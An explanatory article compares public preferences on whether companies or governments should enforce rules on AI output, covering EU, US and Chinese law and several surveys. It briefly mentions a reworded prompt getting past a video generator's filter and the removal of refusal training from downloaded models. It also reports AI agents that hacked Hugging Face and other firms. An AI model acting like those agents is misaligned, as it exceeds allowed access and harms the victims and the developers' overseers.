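# Who should enforce rules on AI behavior: public preferences between companies and governments

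## What it means to enforce rules on AI output

An output rule limits what an artificial intelligence (AI) system may say, make or help with. Some output rules are laws, such as a ban on sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos of real people). Others are company policies, such as a chatbot developer's ban on helping with fraud. Enforcement means making these rules hold in practice by training a model to decline certain requests, filtering its output, closing accounts, inspecting companies, fining them or taking them to court. Pollsters in many countries have asked the public who should enforce the rules, usually offering a choice between the companies that build the systems, governments, both together, or an independent body.

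In practice, enforcement is a series of decisions by different people, though questions like these treat it as a single act. One request is enough to illustrate most of these decisions.

### One request, from law to penalty

Suppose a user asks a video generator for a clip of a serving minister confessing to taking bribes. The election is a week away and the confession never happened.

The law applies before the company has done anything. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires disclosure of the clip but does not forbid it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) lists a video of someone resembling a politician giving a speech as an example of a deepfake, whether or not its maker meant to deceive anybody. The company offering the generator must embed a mark that software can detect, and a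 campaign consultancy that uses it must also put a visible label on the clip. A private individual who posts the same clip from a personal account does not have to label it, because the Act exempts purely personal use, and a satirist may label it in a way that does not spoil the joke. Minnesota went further in 2023 and made it a crime to spread a deepfake within 90 days before an election without the depicted person's consent, if other conditions are also met, according to the text in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026).

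The company's usage policy, the terms that a customer accepts, comes next. It can be much stricter than the law. For example, a company can prohibit fake videos of any candidate at any time of year without needing a vote. Some developers also publish a longer document about how the model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. This document guides the people who train the model. It matters most in unclear cases, such as when the user says the clip is satire or asks for an invented minister who happens to look like the real one.

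Developers then train the model to follow the written rules. They give it examples of good and bad responses and reward the good ones, until it usually declines a request like this one. Training can't guarantee a refusal, and a reworded request may still get through. Outsiders can check what a company promised, but they can't see much of how its engineers carried it out. *That Violates My Policies*, a comparison of eight leading AI companies by The Future of Free Speech, a research group at Vanderbilt University, found that none of them disclosed its training data or its reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of training.

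The user sees only the result, which may be a refusal or something milder. The same researchers describe "soft moderation", in which a chatbot answers but argues against what the user asked for. A video generator might similarly offer an obvious cartoon instead.

Even if the model would comply, a separate filter may block the request before it reaches the model or the video before it reaches the user. Other software looks for patterns across an account, and staff may suspend a user who keeps trying. After the video is published, only remedies remain. A platform can take it down, a prosecutor can bring charges, a regulator can fine someone, or the minister can sue.

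All of this assumes that the company runs the model on its own servers. If it has released the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can download and run a copy. The company's filters and account bans no longer apply to those copies. The trained habits remain, though a skilled user can train those away.

### Four jobs

Survey questions about enforcing rules on AI output often fail to distinguish between four jobs: writing the rule, applying it to actual requests, checking whether it works, and taking the blame when it fails and someone is harmed.

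The EU's newest output rule bans AI systems that make sexually explicit images of real people without their consent, starting on 2 December 2026, as reported in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Legislators wrote the ban, companies apply it, and public authorities check compliance. Companies have a lot of freedom in how they apply it. The amending law lists possible safeguards, among them data cleaning, refusal training, filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection, but doesn't require any particular one. A company that builds a system breaks the ban if it built the system for this purpose, or if such images are a foreseeable and repeatable result and it lacks reasonable safeguards. A business that uses someone else's system breaks the ban only if it sets out to make the images.

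Two supporters of this ban might give different answers about who should enforce it even though they want the same thing. One might say "the government", thinking of the fines, while the other says "the companies", thinking of the refusals. This is the main reason to treat issuing fines and refusing requests as separate jobs when reading any poll on the subject.

Some of the standard labels are also imprecise. Under self-regulation, each company writes and enforces its own output rules and does most of the checking itself. Shared regulation, where companies and governments both hold responsibility, could mean that governments write rules and companies apply them, or that companies write rules and public inspectors check them. A respondent who ticks "both" has not said which of these quite different systems they prefer.

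### Who does the jobs in the European Union

The EU has the most formal division of labor. Enforcement of much of the AI Act began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office, a unit of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It also supervises products that developers build on their own general-purpose models, and AI inside the largest online platforms. National authorities supervise most other systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions. In the fake minister example, the AI Office would deal with a developer that failed to mark its videos, while a national authority would normally deal with the consultancy that left off the label. The developer or the consultancy could be fined up to €15 million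 or, for a company, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

The Commission has stronger tools over providers of the most advanced models. Its help page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* lists the power to demand information, get access to a model for testing, require safety measures, fine the provider, and restrict or recall the model. The page says the Commission would rather start with "technical compliance dialogues" and keep its formal powers in reserve. The Commission may not have enough staff to use those powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites an assessment by the group Pour Demain that planned staffing looks inadequate and that the unit supervising general-purpose models needs at least 160 people by 2030.

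Companies still help write the rules, or at least agree to them. More than 180 organisations have signed a voluntary code of practice on how to mark and label AI content, and regulators treat signing it as the straightforward way to show compliance.

The first big test of the new powers may concern hacking by AI agents more than the content AI produces. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that month, over AI agents that hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face and three other firms. The closer precedent for output rules is the investigation of the platform X that the Commission opened in January 2026 under an older law, the Digital Services Act, over sexual images made with the chatbot Grok.

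### Who does the jobs in the United States

In the United States, companies write most of the rules on AI output, largely because the First Amendment bars government from restricting most speech. European legislators have more freedom to write such rules.

States have tried anyway, with mixed results. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law that would have made platforms remove reported deepfakes of candidates near elections (Bloomberg Government, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, 2025). Minnesota's election deepfake law has survived so far. A federal appeals court refused to block it in February 2026, but only because of who was suing and what emergency relief they could claim, so the free-speech question is still open. The challengers' lawyers write in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* that the court is now holding the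 case for possible coordination with a similar one from X.

Minnesota's legislators voted 197 to 1 in May 2026 to ban AI "nudification" tools. xAI, which makes Grok, sued days before the ban took effect, and a judge has twice declined to suspend it, partly because xAI waited so long to sue, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). A guest on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) said the law is unusual in targeting the tool's maker and should be easier to defend than California's attempt to limit political speech.

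Congress has passed few laws that directly address AI output. The only enacted law in the law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025) was the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which targets intimate images posted without consent. In the tracker's August 2026 edition, a bill against AI impersonation with intent to defraud had been introduced but had not advanced.

The larger federal fight is over advanced models in general. The White House spent much of 2025 trying to limit state regulation of AI. *China's AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression* (Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, 2025) describes an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A year later, by contrast, three serious bills in Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws,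 according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The White House has meanwhile given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. These measures would add considerable government oversight, but the bills focus on what the July draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) calls the "development and deployment" of frontier AI. Companies would still mostly decide what their chatbots may say, such as whether they may joke about a minister.

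### Who does the jobs in China

China's central rule is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama explain that the measures require companies offering generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and to limit material that could undermine the state's authority, encourage regions to break away, or harm the economy or the social order. The clip of the confessing minister would almost certainly violate the measures, even if it were labeled and the company's own policy allowed it.

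The measures also regulate an earlier stage of AI development than most Western rules do, by setting standards for training data. Ge Chen, a legal scholar whose work Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama draw on, interprets these standards as requiring developers to leave out material that the Communist Party considers politically sensitive. So the state writes the rules, companies apply them in advance, and courts and officials interpret terms like "social order" broadly when they check compliance. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, who work for a free-speech organisation, call the system "censorship by design", but the duty to uphold official values is in the regulation itself.

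### Legitimacy, censorship and the values in the model

The public can reject an enforcement arrangement that works well in theory. Legitimacy is the public's acceptance that an actor has the right to make and enforce a rule, even among people who dislike the rule. A voter who would have shared the fake confession regards the restriction as legitimate if she thinks parliament was entitled to impose it, while a voter who approves of the restriction but resents a foreign company imposing it does not. Polls that ask only whether people like a rule do not measure its legitimacy.

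Censorship is the suppression of lawful expression. American constitutional law restricts censorship by the state, so a company that refuses to make the clip censors nobody in the legal sense, though many people would still call the refusal censorship. Cases where officials press a company to change its own rules are harder to classify. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama note that when a reporter asked Donald Trump whether Meta had loosened its moderation in response to his threats, he answered "Probably." European law treats even the ban on non-consensual sexual images as an interference with free expression, though one defended as justified and narrow.

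An alignment target is the set of values or standards that a model's developers train it to follow, such as accuracy, harm prevention, fairness or political neutrality. The target affects how a model responds to a request for the clip of the minister. A model trained for accuracy might make the clip if it carries a prominent label. One trained to prevent harm would probably refuse in election week, and one trained for neutrality would have to treat a request about the opposition leader the same way. Governments can influence targets as well as individual outputs. "Core socialist values" is one target set by government, and a US order against "woke AI" makes truth-seeking and neutrality conditions for models that federal agencies buy.

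An alignment target is politically sustainable if public support for it lasts when the government, the enforcer or the wording of the question changes. Support may survive one of these changes but not another. People may back neutrality while their own party is in power and lose interest afterwards, or back harm prevention until they learn which agency will define harm. Companies and governments can also want different things from the same model, as Anthropic and the Pentagon did in their dispute over limits on military use.

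### How surveys measure the choice

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from two survey methods. One is the forced choice, which makes respondents pick from a few options with no middle answer, such as whether companies or the government should set limits on what AI can produce. It reveals which way people lean when they would otherwise say "both" or "not sure". But it also makes people with no opinion choose, and their answers look the same as firm convictions. It can't show that someone wants the government to write rules and companies to apply them, unless the researcher offers that option.

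A conjoint experiment measures how each part of a policy affects people's choices. Researchers break a policy into features, such as who writes the rule, who checks compliance, what the AI system does with a banned request, and what the penalty is. A computer then builds proposals by picking a version of each feature at random. Respondents see two proposals side by side, choose one, and repeat this several times. Because the computer picks at random, proposals with an independent checker have, on average, the same mix of penalties and other features as proposals without one. If respondents choose the proposals with an independent checker more often, the checker is the reason.

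The usual summary is the marginal mean, which is how often people choose proposals with a given feature, averaged over all the other features:

marginal mean = times chosen ÷ times shown

Suppose a survey shows respondents 2,000 proposals that include an independent checker, and they choose 1,100 of them (the numbers are invented). The marginal mean for that feature is 55%. Respondents must choose one proposal from each pair, so 50% would mean the feature makes no difference.

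An average of 50% can conceal disagreement between parties, for example if one party's voters choose government enforcement 60% of the time and the other's 40%. A marginal mean above 50% does not show majority support, because respondents who dislike both proposals still have to choose one.

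## The case for leaving the rules to companies

Companies already write most of the rules on AI output in the United States, so supporters of self-regulation there are mostly defending the current arrangement. They argue that companies understand their own systems and can change them quickly, that unhappy users can switch to another product, and that a government with power over AI output could use that power against its critics. People first made these arguments about social media, and most polling on them is still about social media.

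### Knowledge, exit and fear of the state

Suppose that, a week before an election, users discover a prompt that gets past a video generator's filter and produces a fake video of a minister confessing. The developer's staff can find the prompt in their logs, block it the same afternoon and check whether the fix also blocks harmless satire. A legislature would need months to change a law, and a regulator would first have to learn how the filter works.

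The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank in Washington, argues that social media platforms need rules they can apply effectively and consistently to billions of pieces of content, and that government regulation generally undermines this. It grants that platforms may be biased, but expects government to "only make them worse". European legislators accept part of this argument, since their ban on non-consensual sexual images lets companies choose their safeguards.

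Companies' knowledge of their systems is a better reason to let them apply rules than to let them write the rules. Members of parliament don't need to understand a filter to decide that a fake confession must carry a label. Writing and applying a rule are harder to separate when the rule is vague, such as a ban on "harmful" medical advice. Nobody can tell which advice the ban covers until engineers try it on real requests, so the people who run the system end up deciding much of what "harmful" means.

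Competition also gives companies a reason to set sensible rules. A novelist whose chatbot refuses to write a murder scene can switch to a rival's, and a school can drop a product that produces abuse. According to *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences* (Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues, 2026), social media companies risk losing users if they moderate too little, and risk a backlash and accusations of bias if they moderate too much. *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology* (2021) presents an economic model in which a self-interested platform moderates content even if it cares about no social cause.

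X cut its moderation teams after Elon Musk bought it. Its engagement and profitability then declined, according to *Public Attitudes on Content Moderation and Freedom of Expression*, a blog post from the Bavarian research institute bidt. Much else about the company changed at the same time, so the decline is only weak evidence that users and advertisers punish lax rules.

Even a company that responds perfectly to its customers may set the wrong rules for everyone else. The platform in the economic model was more willing to moderate than a planner seeking the best result for society would be, and the researchers concluded that government can have grounds to intervene. Being able to leave also protects only customers. The minister in the fake video and a woman whose colleague uses the video generator to make a sexual image of her aren't its customers, so they can't punish the company by leaving.

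People who fear state control worry about how far a bad rule would reach. A company that bans jokes about ministers affects only its own chatbot, but a government ban would cover every chatbot, and ministers would be among the people who made it. China is the obvious example. The Cato Institute also sees pressure from both left and right in democracies. From the left, it cites New York's hate speech law and the EU's Digital Services Act. From the right, it cites laws in Texas and Florida that try to force platforms to host certain political speakers. Even voters who trust the current government with this power have to consider how the next one might use it.

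A law can unintentionally suppress lawful speech. If a company can be fined for letting bad output through but faces no penalty for refusing too much, it will tend to refuse too much. *What we can and cannot expect from the exercise of public functions*, a paper on how platforms moved from self-regulation to legal mandates, treats the risk that state-mandated content rules pose to free expression as one of the main problems with that change.

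Some users share these worries. *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media* (2023) reports interviews with users about who should decide what appears in their feeds. One participant trusted large platforms to know what was happening in the news. Two others feared that government intervention would bring bureaucracy and politically motivated censorship. They didn't want to leave everything to companies either, and suggested a body of lawmakers from different countries.

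Company rules don't keep governments out, however, because officials can press a company in private, as Donald Trump's remark about Meta suggests. Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2025), in *What People Want from Platforms Isn't What Musk and Zuckerberg Are Selling*, accuse technology executives of yielding to autocratic pressure and censoring anti-regime content to protect their business. A statute is at least public, and a company can challenge it in court, as xAI has done in Minnesota. Supporters of self-regulation can reply that private pressure is a reason to restrain officials, and that formal powers would make the pressure stronger.

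Companies also don't always protect speech when governments leave them alone. The Future of Free Speech reported that vague rules had often led to undue restrictions on speech and access to information, though some models had become more open by April 2025. Supporters of company rules can point to how quickly that changed, but critics can answer that companies could reverse it just as quickly.

### What people in eight countries chose

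The best survey evidence for company rules is in *What do people want?*, a report from the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 16,758 people online between 1 and 25 October 2024, about 2,000 in each of Argentina, Brazil, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Spain, the UK and the US. Ipsos used quotas to match each country's population by age, gender, region and political orientation. The samples were not random, so the researchers can't calculate a margin of error. They also warn that online surveys may miss people who are rarely online.

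Respondents had to say who "should have greater responsibility for policies or guidance" about what content each kind of platform allows. They could choose the platform, the national government or "don't know". Nobody could choose both, so the question was close to a forced choice. *Most people want platforms (not governments) to be responsible for moderating content*, a later Reuters Institute article on the same data, explains that the survey used two options because this makes answers more reliable.

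For social media, search engines, video networks and messaging apps, between 51% and 70% of people in every country chose the platform. Generative AI, the category that includes chatbots such as ChatGPT, was the exception. The full report, Ejaz et al. (2024), *Views on platforms and the digital public sphere*, shows how far opinion moved between social media and AI:

| | Social media: company | Social media: government | Generative AI: company | Generative AI: government |
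|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 51% | 40% | 36% | 51% |
| US | 57% | 30% | 38% | 46% |
| Germany | 52% | 34% | 40% | 43% |
| Spain | 58% | 28% | 47% | 38% |
| Eight-country average | 61% | 28% | 48% | 39% |

The remaining respondents answered "don't know". British support for government is 50% in the later article and 51% in the report, but the UK leans clearly towards the state on either figure. The researchers call the gaps in the US and Germany small, which is fair for Germany, where the two answers are three points apart. The American gap is eight points, and Americans also showed the largest shift, with support for company control 19 points lower for AI than for social media.

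If the average gives each country equal weight, the 48% to 39% lead for companies on generative AI comes largely from Latin America and East Asia. Argentina, Brazil, Japan and South Korea must then together average about 56% for companies and 34% for government. In three of the four Western countries in the table, more people chose the government.

Ejaz et al. suggest that AI differs because people view generative AI more negatively than most other platforms, and because they may want government to do more when a technology is new. The later article adds that people in the UK are more sceptical of AI than people elsewhere, which fits the British result.

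Men, younger people and people who feel positive about new technology were more likely to want AI companies to decide. For social media, age and gender made little difference, and even people who felt it had harmed them personally were only slightly more in favor of government.

Political leaning mattered more. Averaged over the eight countries, 66% of people on the right and 59% on the left wanted social media companies to have the greater responsibility for their own policies. The gap was 13 points in the UK (57% to 44%) and Brazil (74% to 61%), 12 in Argentina (77% to 65%) and 9 in the US (62% to 53%). In Japan, the left was one point ahead. Some of these groups contain only about 300 people, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but the right was more favourable to companies in seven of the eight countries. At least half of each side chose the companies in Germany, and a majority of each side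 did in the other countries, except on the British left.

### Holding companies responsible

Another result from the same survey seems to point the other way. Asked whether platforms should be "held responsible or not responsible" for showing potentially false information that users post, clear majorities in every country wanted social media platforms held responsible, from 64% in Germany and 65% in the US to 75% in the UK and 77% in South Korea. Smaller majorities wanted messaging apps held responsible, including 58% in both Germany and the US. People on the left were again more likely to want social media platforms held responsible (80%, compared with 65% on the right).

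Both answers make sense if people separate writing a rule from taking the blame when it fails. A parent can let a school write its own safety rules and still expect the school to pay if it ignores them. *Policy Primer for Free Expression and Content Moderation* (2024), by the American advocacy group Public Knowledge, proposes a legal version of this idea, in which users could hold platforms liable for failing to enforce the standards in their own terms of service. The company would write the rule and a court would enforce it. However, a company could reduce its liability by promising less.

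Many supporters of self-regulation would dislike that arrangement, though. American law gives platforms broad immunity for what users post, so the 65% of Americans who want platforms held responsible may be asking for a legal change that would bring in the courts. But some may want only public criticism or a correction next to a false post, neither of which requires the state. The researchers mention Community Notes, the system on X in which users add context to posts, as one self-regulatory model. Fines would require an official or a judge to decide what counts as false. The survey question covers all of these responses, so it doesn't show majority support for fines, but it is hard to read as support for unaccountable companies.

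People's low opinion of politicians probably explains some of the preference for platforms. When respondents said which groups divide their country and which bring it together, politicians had a net score of −55, against −13 for social media. A fear of state censorship in particular doesn't explain the preference, since about as many respondents worried about technology companies limiting free expression online (66%) as about government regulations doing so (65%). People who chose the platforms often worried about them too.

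### When people can also choose citizens

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) and Oxford surveyed about 13,500 people aged 16 to 69 in Australia, Brazil, France, Germany, Greece, Slovakia, South Africa, Sweden, the UK and the US in October and November 2024. According to TUM's *Majority support moderation on social media platforms* (2025), 35% said platform operators should be mainly responsible for creating a safe environment on social media, 31% said individual citizens and 30% said governments.

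Support for platforms varied fairly little, from 29% in France, Greece and South Africa to 39% in Germany, the UK and Brazil. Support for governments ranged from 14% in Slovakia to 37% in Germany and France, and in France more people chose governments than platforms. In Sweden, 39% chose individual citizens, compared with 17% in Germany.

These figures offer much weaker support for companies than the Reuters Institute's 61% to 28%. The extra option can't account for the whole difference, because creating a safe environment is also a broader task than writing content policies. Supporters of self-regulation could still point out that two-thirds of people chose somebody other than the government, but those who chose citizens haven't endorsed company rules. They may want users to block, report or argue with abusive people themselves.

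The survey results are clearer on what people want done. Across the ten countries, 79% thought platforms should remove incitements to violence, and even in the US, where support was lowest, 63% agreed. In an experiment within the survey, Theocharis and colleagues showed each respondent a post that called a group "filthy animals", adapted from an example of banned speech in X's guidelines. They varied whether the post attacked people for their ethnicity, gender or sexual orientation. Respondents could choose to leave the post up, add a warning, limit its reach, delete it or suspend the account. Support for intervention was widespread in every country, though lower in the US, and it varied little with the group attacked. At least in this extreme case, most people agreed with a rule that a company had written for itself.

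Companies don't always keep such rules. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would loosen its moderation, citing free expression. The Munich and Oxford researchers argued in their 2025 article that this wasn't what users wanted. They had asked people to place themselves between a platform free of misinformation "because of platform content moderation" and one where anyone could post anything, and most leaned towards moderation. The result weakens the claim that competition keeps company rules close to public opinion, but it gives little direct support to government rules, because the question described moderation as something the platform does.

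### How far the answers carry over to AI

Several of these results depend on users writing the posts. A social network decides whether to keep what other people wrote, while a chatbot produces its own text. If a chatbot falsely accuses a real person of a crime, no user posted the lie, so there is a stronger reason to blame the company. Neither survey tested this, because the Reuters Institute asked about responsibility for false information only on social media, video networks and messaging apps, and the Munich and Oxford question covered only social media. "Individual citizens", a popular answer for social media, would also mean something different for AI, perhaps the person who typed the request.

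The argument that users can leave is in one way stronger for chatbots than for social networks. Users lose much less by changing chatbots than by leaving a social network, which cuts them off from the people who stay. That should make competition between AI companies more effective. But a chatbot refuses in a private conversation, whereas a deleted post often leaves a public trace. A user may never learn that a rival would have answered, or that the chatbot left something out.

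People also had little experience of AI when they answered. In October 2024 only 7% of the Reuters Institute's respondents had used generative AI for political news in the previous week, and 27% trusted it for that purpose, compared with 55% for search engines. Use has since grown. The share of people who use AI weekly to get information rose from 11% to 24% in a year, according to the Reuters Institute's *Gen AI and News Report 2025* (2025). By 2026, 10% of people across 48 markets used chatbots for news, according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026). If familiarity makes people more positive about AI, support for company control could grow, since people who like new technology already favour company control. But more experience of AI's mistakes could reduce that support.

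Neither team appears to have repeated its question about who should be responsible. The closest update is the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* for 2025, which asked people in 48 markets about the removal of harmful or offensive but legal content from social media. It found that 32% thought platforms removed too little and 18% too much. In the US, 48% of people on the right said too much and 44% of those on the left said too little. These answers show how much moderation people want, but not whether they want companies or governments to do it.

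Newer evidence about AI itself is less favourable to companies. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people who judged hypothetical proposals for regulating AI tended to prefer public governance to private self-regulation.

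## The case for rules made by governments

Supporters of government rules are concerned about people who are affected by AI output but never accepted a company's terms of service. For example, a woman whose colleague uses a video generator to make a sexual image of her has no account to cancel, but she can vote. Supporters want elected legislators to set limits for every company and penalties for breaking them.

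### Why a company's promise may not be enough

A legislature that bans sexual deepfakes has to debate the ban in public, and voters can remove the members who get it wrong. The staff who write a chatbot's usage policy are not elected. Most regulators aren't either, but they apply a law that legislators can amend, and a company that thinks they have gone too far can sue. American courts also protect speech from lawmakers, as in the California deepfake case, but not from company policies.

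A law also applies to every firm in the country at once. If two of three video generators refuse to fake a minister's confession, someone who wants the clip will use the third, so the two careful companies lose business and the minister is no better off. Switching may discipline companies that refuse too much, but when a rule protects people other than the customer, switching rewards the company that refuses least. A law that covers all three generators removes that reward. It does much less about foreign services, or about models that people download and run themselves.

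Voluntary commitments often lack penalties. Around the start of October 2026, Donald Trump announced that several leading AI developers had agreed to follow safety principles, including independent audits. The agreements include no consequences for companies that ignore them, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026). The EU's AI Act backs its rules with fines.

Companies that police themselves also have a conflict of interest. The same firm decides how strictly to interpret its rules, measures its own compliance, and earns money from the product. This conflict matters most when the harmful feature is popular. When people used Grok to make sexual images of others, xAI was free to set its own limits. The European Commission's investigation and Minnesota's ban came afterwards.

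Governments have conflicts of interest too. A minister who bans jokes about ministers, for example, is protecting himself. The case for government rules is therefore stronger for sexual deepfakes than for political satire, because a company can profit from the harm deepfakes cause, while officials gain little by restricting them too heavily.

Giving governments the job doesn't remove companies' influence either. In *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025), AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, describes how the European Commission changed its tone within a year of celebrating the AI Act. The Commission's next big plan for AI mentioned innovation 62 times in 25 pages. The researchers attribute the change partly to pressure from the Trump administration and a handful of large technology companies. An elected government can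 write weak rules, and voters may not notice until something goes wrong.

### An experiment in seven countries

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg, political scientists at the universities of Gothenburg and Stockholm, used a conjoint experiment to measure how much people care who writes the rules for AI. In December 2025 the survey company Dynata recruited 14,239 adults from online panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US, with at least 2,000 in each country. Quotas and weights matched each sample to the country's population by age, gender and education.

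Respondents compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare, with the topics in random order. Before each topic, they read a short text about the benefits and risks. Each proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to strengthen innovation, was written by either government authorities or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. Respondents chose one proposal from each pair and rated both on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support).

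People chose proposals aimed at safety about 12 points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. They chose government proposals only about 3 points more often than proposals from technology firms, and international proposals about 3 points more often than national ones. The purpose of a proposal therefore affected their choices about four times as much as who made it.

A gap of 3 points means marginal means of about 51.5% for government and 48.5% for technology firms. These figures slightly understate the preference for government, because some pairs gave respondents no choice of author. Three features with two versions each make eight possible proposals, and the software never paired a proposal with an identical one. That leaves seven possible partners for any proposal, and three of them have the same author. Both proposals therefore shared an author in 3/7, or about 43%, of pairs.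 In a pair of two government proposals, one must win and one must lose, which adds exactly 50% to the average. The share that government won in the other 57% of pairs, *g*, follows from:

51.5% = (0.43 × 50%) + (0.57 × *g*)

*g* = (51.5% − 21.5%) ÷ 0.57 ≈ 52.6%

When the two proposals had different kinds of author, respondents preferred the government's by roughly 52.6% to 47.4%. This split is calculated from the paper's figures and isn't reported in the paper itself. The government's advantage is small compared with the effect of order, since respondents chose whichever proposal came first 55.8% of the time. Both kinds of author came first equally often, so order doesn't bias the result.

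The paper's regression estimates also imply that, among national proposals, people would choose a safety rule written by technology firms about 53% of the time and an innovation rule written by government about 44% of the time. A government that loosened its rules to help industry could therefore be less popular than companies that kept strict ones. Company rules weren't unpopular, either. Even the least popular combination, a national rule that technology firms write to promote innovation, had an average rating of about 4.5, slightly above the neutral point of 4.

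The researchers conclude that governments seeking lasting public support should focus on safety and strengthen public oversight. Their data support the advice about safety much more strongly than the advice about oversight.

### Where people preferred government

Countries differed widely, which the pooled result does not show. The table gives the margin, in points, by which people in each country chose government over technology firms, and safety over innovation. A minus sign means they leaned towards the firms.

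| | Government over firms | Safety over innovation |
|---|---|---|
| China | 10.5 | 1.3 |
| Germany | 5.7 | 21.0 |
| UK | 5.2 | 22.2 |
| US | 2.8 | 16.8 |
| India | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Brazil | −2.6 | 9.3 |
| South Africa | −3.0 | 14.2 |

People in China, Germany, the UK and the US preferred government, while Brazilians leaned slightly towards companies. The gaps in India and South Africa could easily be due to chance. South Africa's gap is larger than Brazil's but less certain, because very few South Africans with little education took part and Dynata had to weight each of their responses heavily.

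The researchers suggest that people are more open to private rules where the state is less equipped to govern complex technology, which would fit Brazil and South Africa. A year earlier, the Reuters Institute asked a very different question in its survey and found a similar divide over generative AI.

Government's lead also varied by topic, from 4.6 points in policing and 3.4 in warfare to only 0.6 in the workplace, where the difference could be chance. Police forces and armies belong to the state, so it is natural to expect the state to write their rules. Employers, like chatbot companies, are mostly private. If the workplace is the closest of the three topics to a consumer chatbot, the experiment offers little evidence that people want government to write the rules on what chatbots say.

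Left-right ideology made little difference to whether people preferred government or firms, although the researchers had predicted it would. People who saw AI as a risk wanted safety rules more strongly, but they didn't favor government much more than others did. Social position mattered more. People with a degree, a high income and a professional or managerial job had a preference for government 8.6 points stronger than people with none of the three. People who answered three factual questions about AI correctly also leaned further towards government. Government thus appealed most to people who are probably best placed to deal with officials, which is awkward for an argument that starts from people who have no influence over companies.

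### What the experiment leaves open

Respondents chose between "actors developing the proposed regulation". Of the four jobs, this is writing the rule, although the survey's introduction referred more broadly to who is responsible for regulating AI. Respondents were not asked who should check compliance or impose fines. A Brazilian who preferred that technology firms write the rules might still want a court to punish a firm that broke its own rule.

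The order of the questions is a more serious problem. The preference for government was 4.0 points stronger when a topic came second than when it came first, and 2.9 points stronger when it came third. If the three positions average out to the overall gap of 2.9 points, the paper's figures imply a gap of only about half a point on the first topic. People seem to have started with almost no preference and developed one as they went along. Perhaps they thought harder about the issue, or perhaps they got tired and settled on a rule of thumb. Someone who answers a single poll question is in the same position as a respondent on the first topic.

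About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check that told them to ignore a question about their news habits and tick only "Radio" and "TikTok". Leaving them out made the preferences slightly stronger, so careless answers probably made the preferences look weaker than they were.

### How to read the answers from China

China had by far the largest preference for government, and it held for all three topics. Including China raises the average gap from about 1.6 points across the other six countries to 2.9.

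The results from China call for caution. The researchers classify the country as a closed autocracy, and respondents there may see little to gain from telling a stranger that private firms would do a better job than the state. The survey's introduction promised confidentiality and named two Swedish universities, but respondents couldn't check the promise.

In a conjoint experiment, someone who picks a proposal from technology firms can say that she liked its safety purpose or its international scope, rather than admit that she prefers the firms to the government. With only three features, however, this explanation was not always available. In one pair out of seven, the proposals differed only in their author, so people had to choose directly between the government and the firms.

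The other answers from China don't settle whether respondents were being sincere or cautious. They preferred national rules to international ones by 4 points, which fits both a wish to stay close to official views and a sincere view of AI as a national project. They were also the most optimistic about AI of the seven countries, and people who feel that a system works for them have less reason to want a different one.

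Respondents in China who choose companies over the government aren't choosing freedom from the state, because Chinese technology companies already have to apply its content rules. The figure shows that people in China don't openly object to government rules, but it doesn't show whether they regard those rules as legitimate, because legitimacy depends on what people accept when they feel free to refuse.

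### Letting government decide what is safe

AlgoSoc found clearer support for government by asking a different kind of question. In April 2025 it surveyed 6,961 people online in Brazil, Denmark, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and the US, and asked how far they agreed with six statements about regulation. People in all six countries rejected the idea that technology companies should be free to develop AI without government restrictions, and wanted the government to decide when AI is safe or unsafe.

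Brazil and South Africa appear in both studies, but in the later experiment people there didn't prefer government to write the rules. The two results are compatible if people want officials to judge whether a product is safe but don't mind who drafts the standard. Car regulation works partly like this, since industry engineers help write many technical standards and public authorities decide which cars may go on the road. Differences in method may also explain part of the discrepancy. Respondents in the earlier study could agree with all six statements at once, and people tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable, while the conjoint experiment required them to make trade-offs.

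AlgoSoc's respondents wanted only high-risk AI systems to be regulated. Few people would consider a chatbot's joke about a minister high-risk, though many might include a system that produces sexual images of real people. Respondents also wanted users to have a right to complain, and developers to involve citizens in designing AI. When asked what regulation should protect, people in every country put human rights first, ahead of the economy and national security. Many respondents were ambivalent about how to regulate, so these preferences may be easier to change than they seem.

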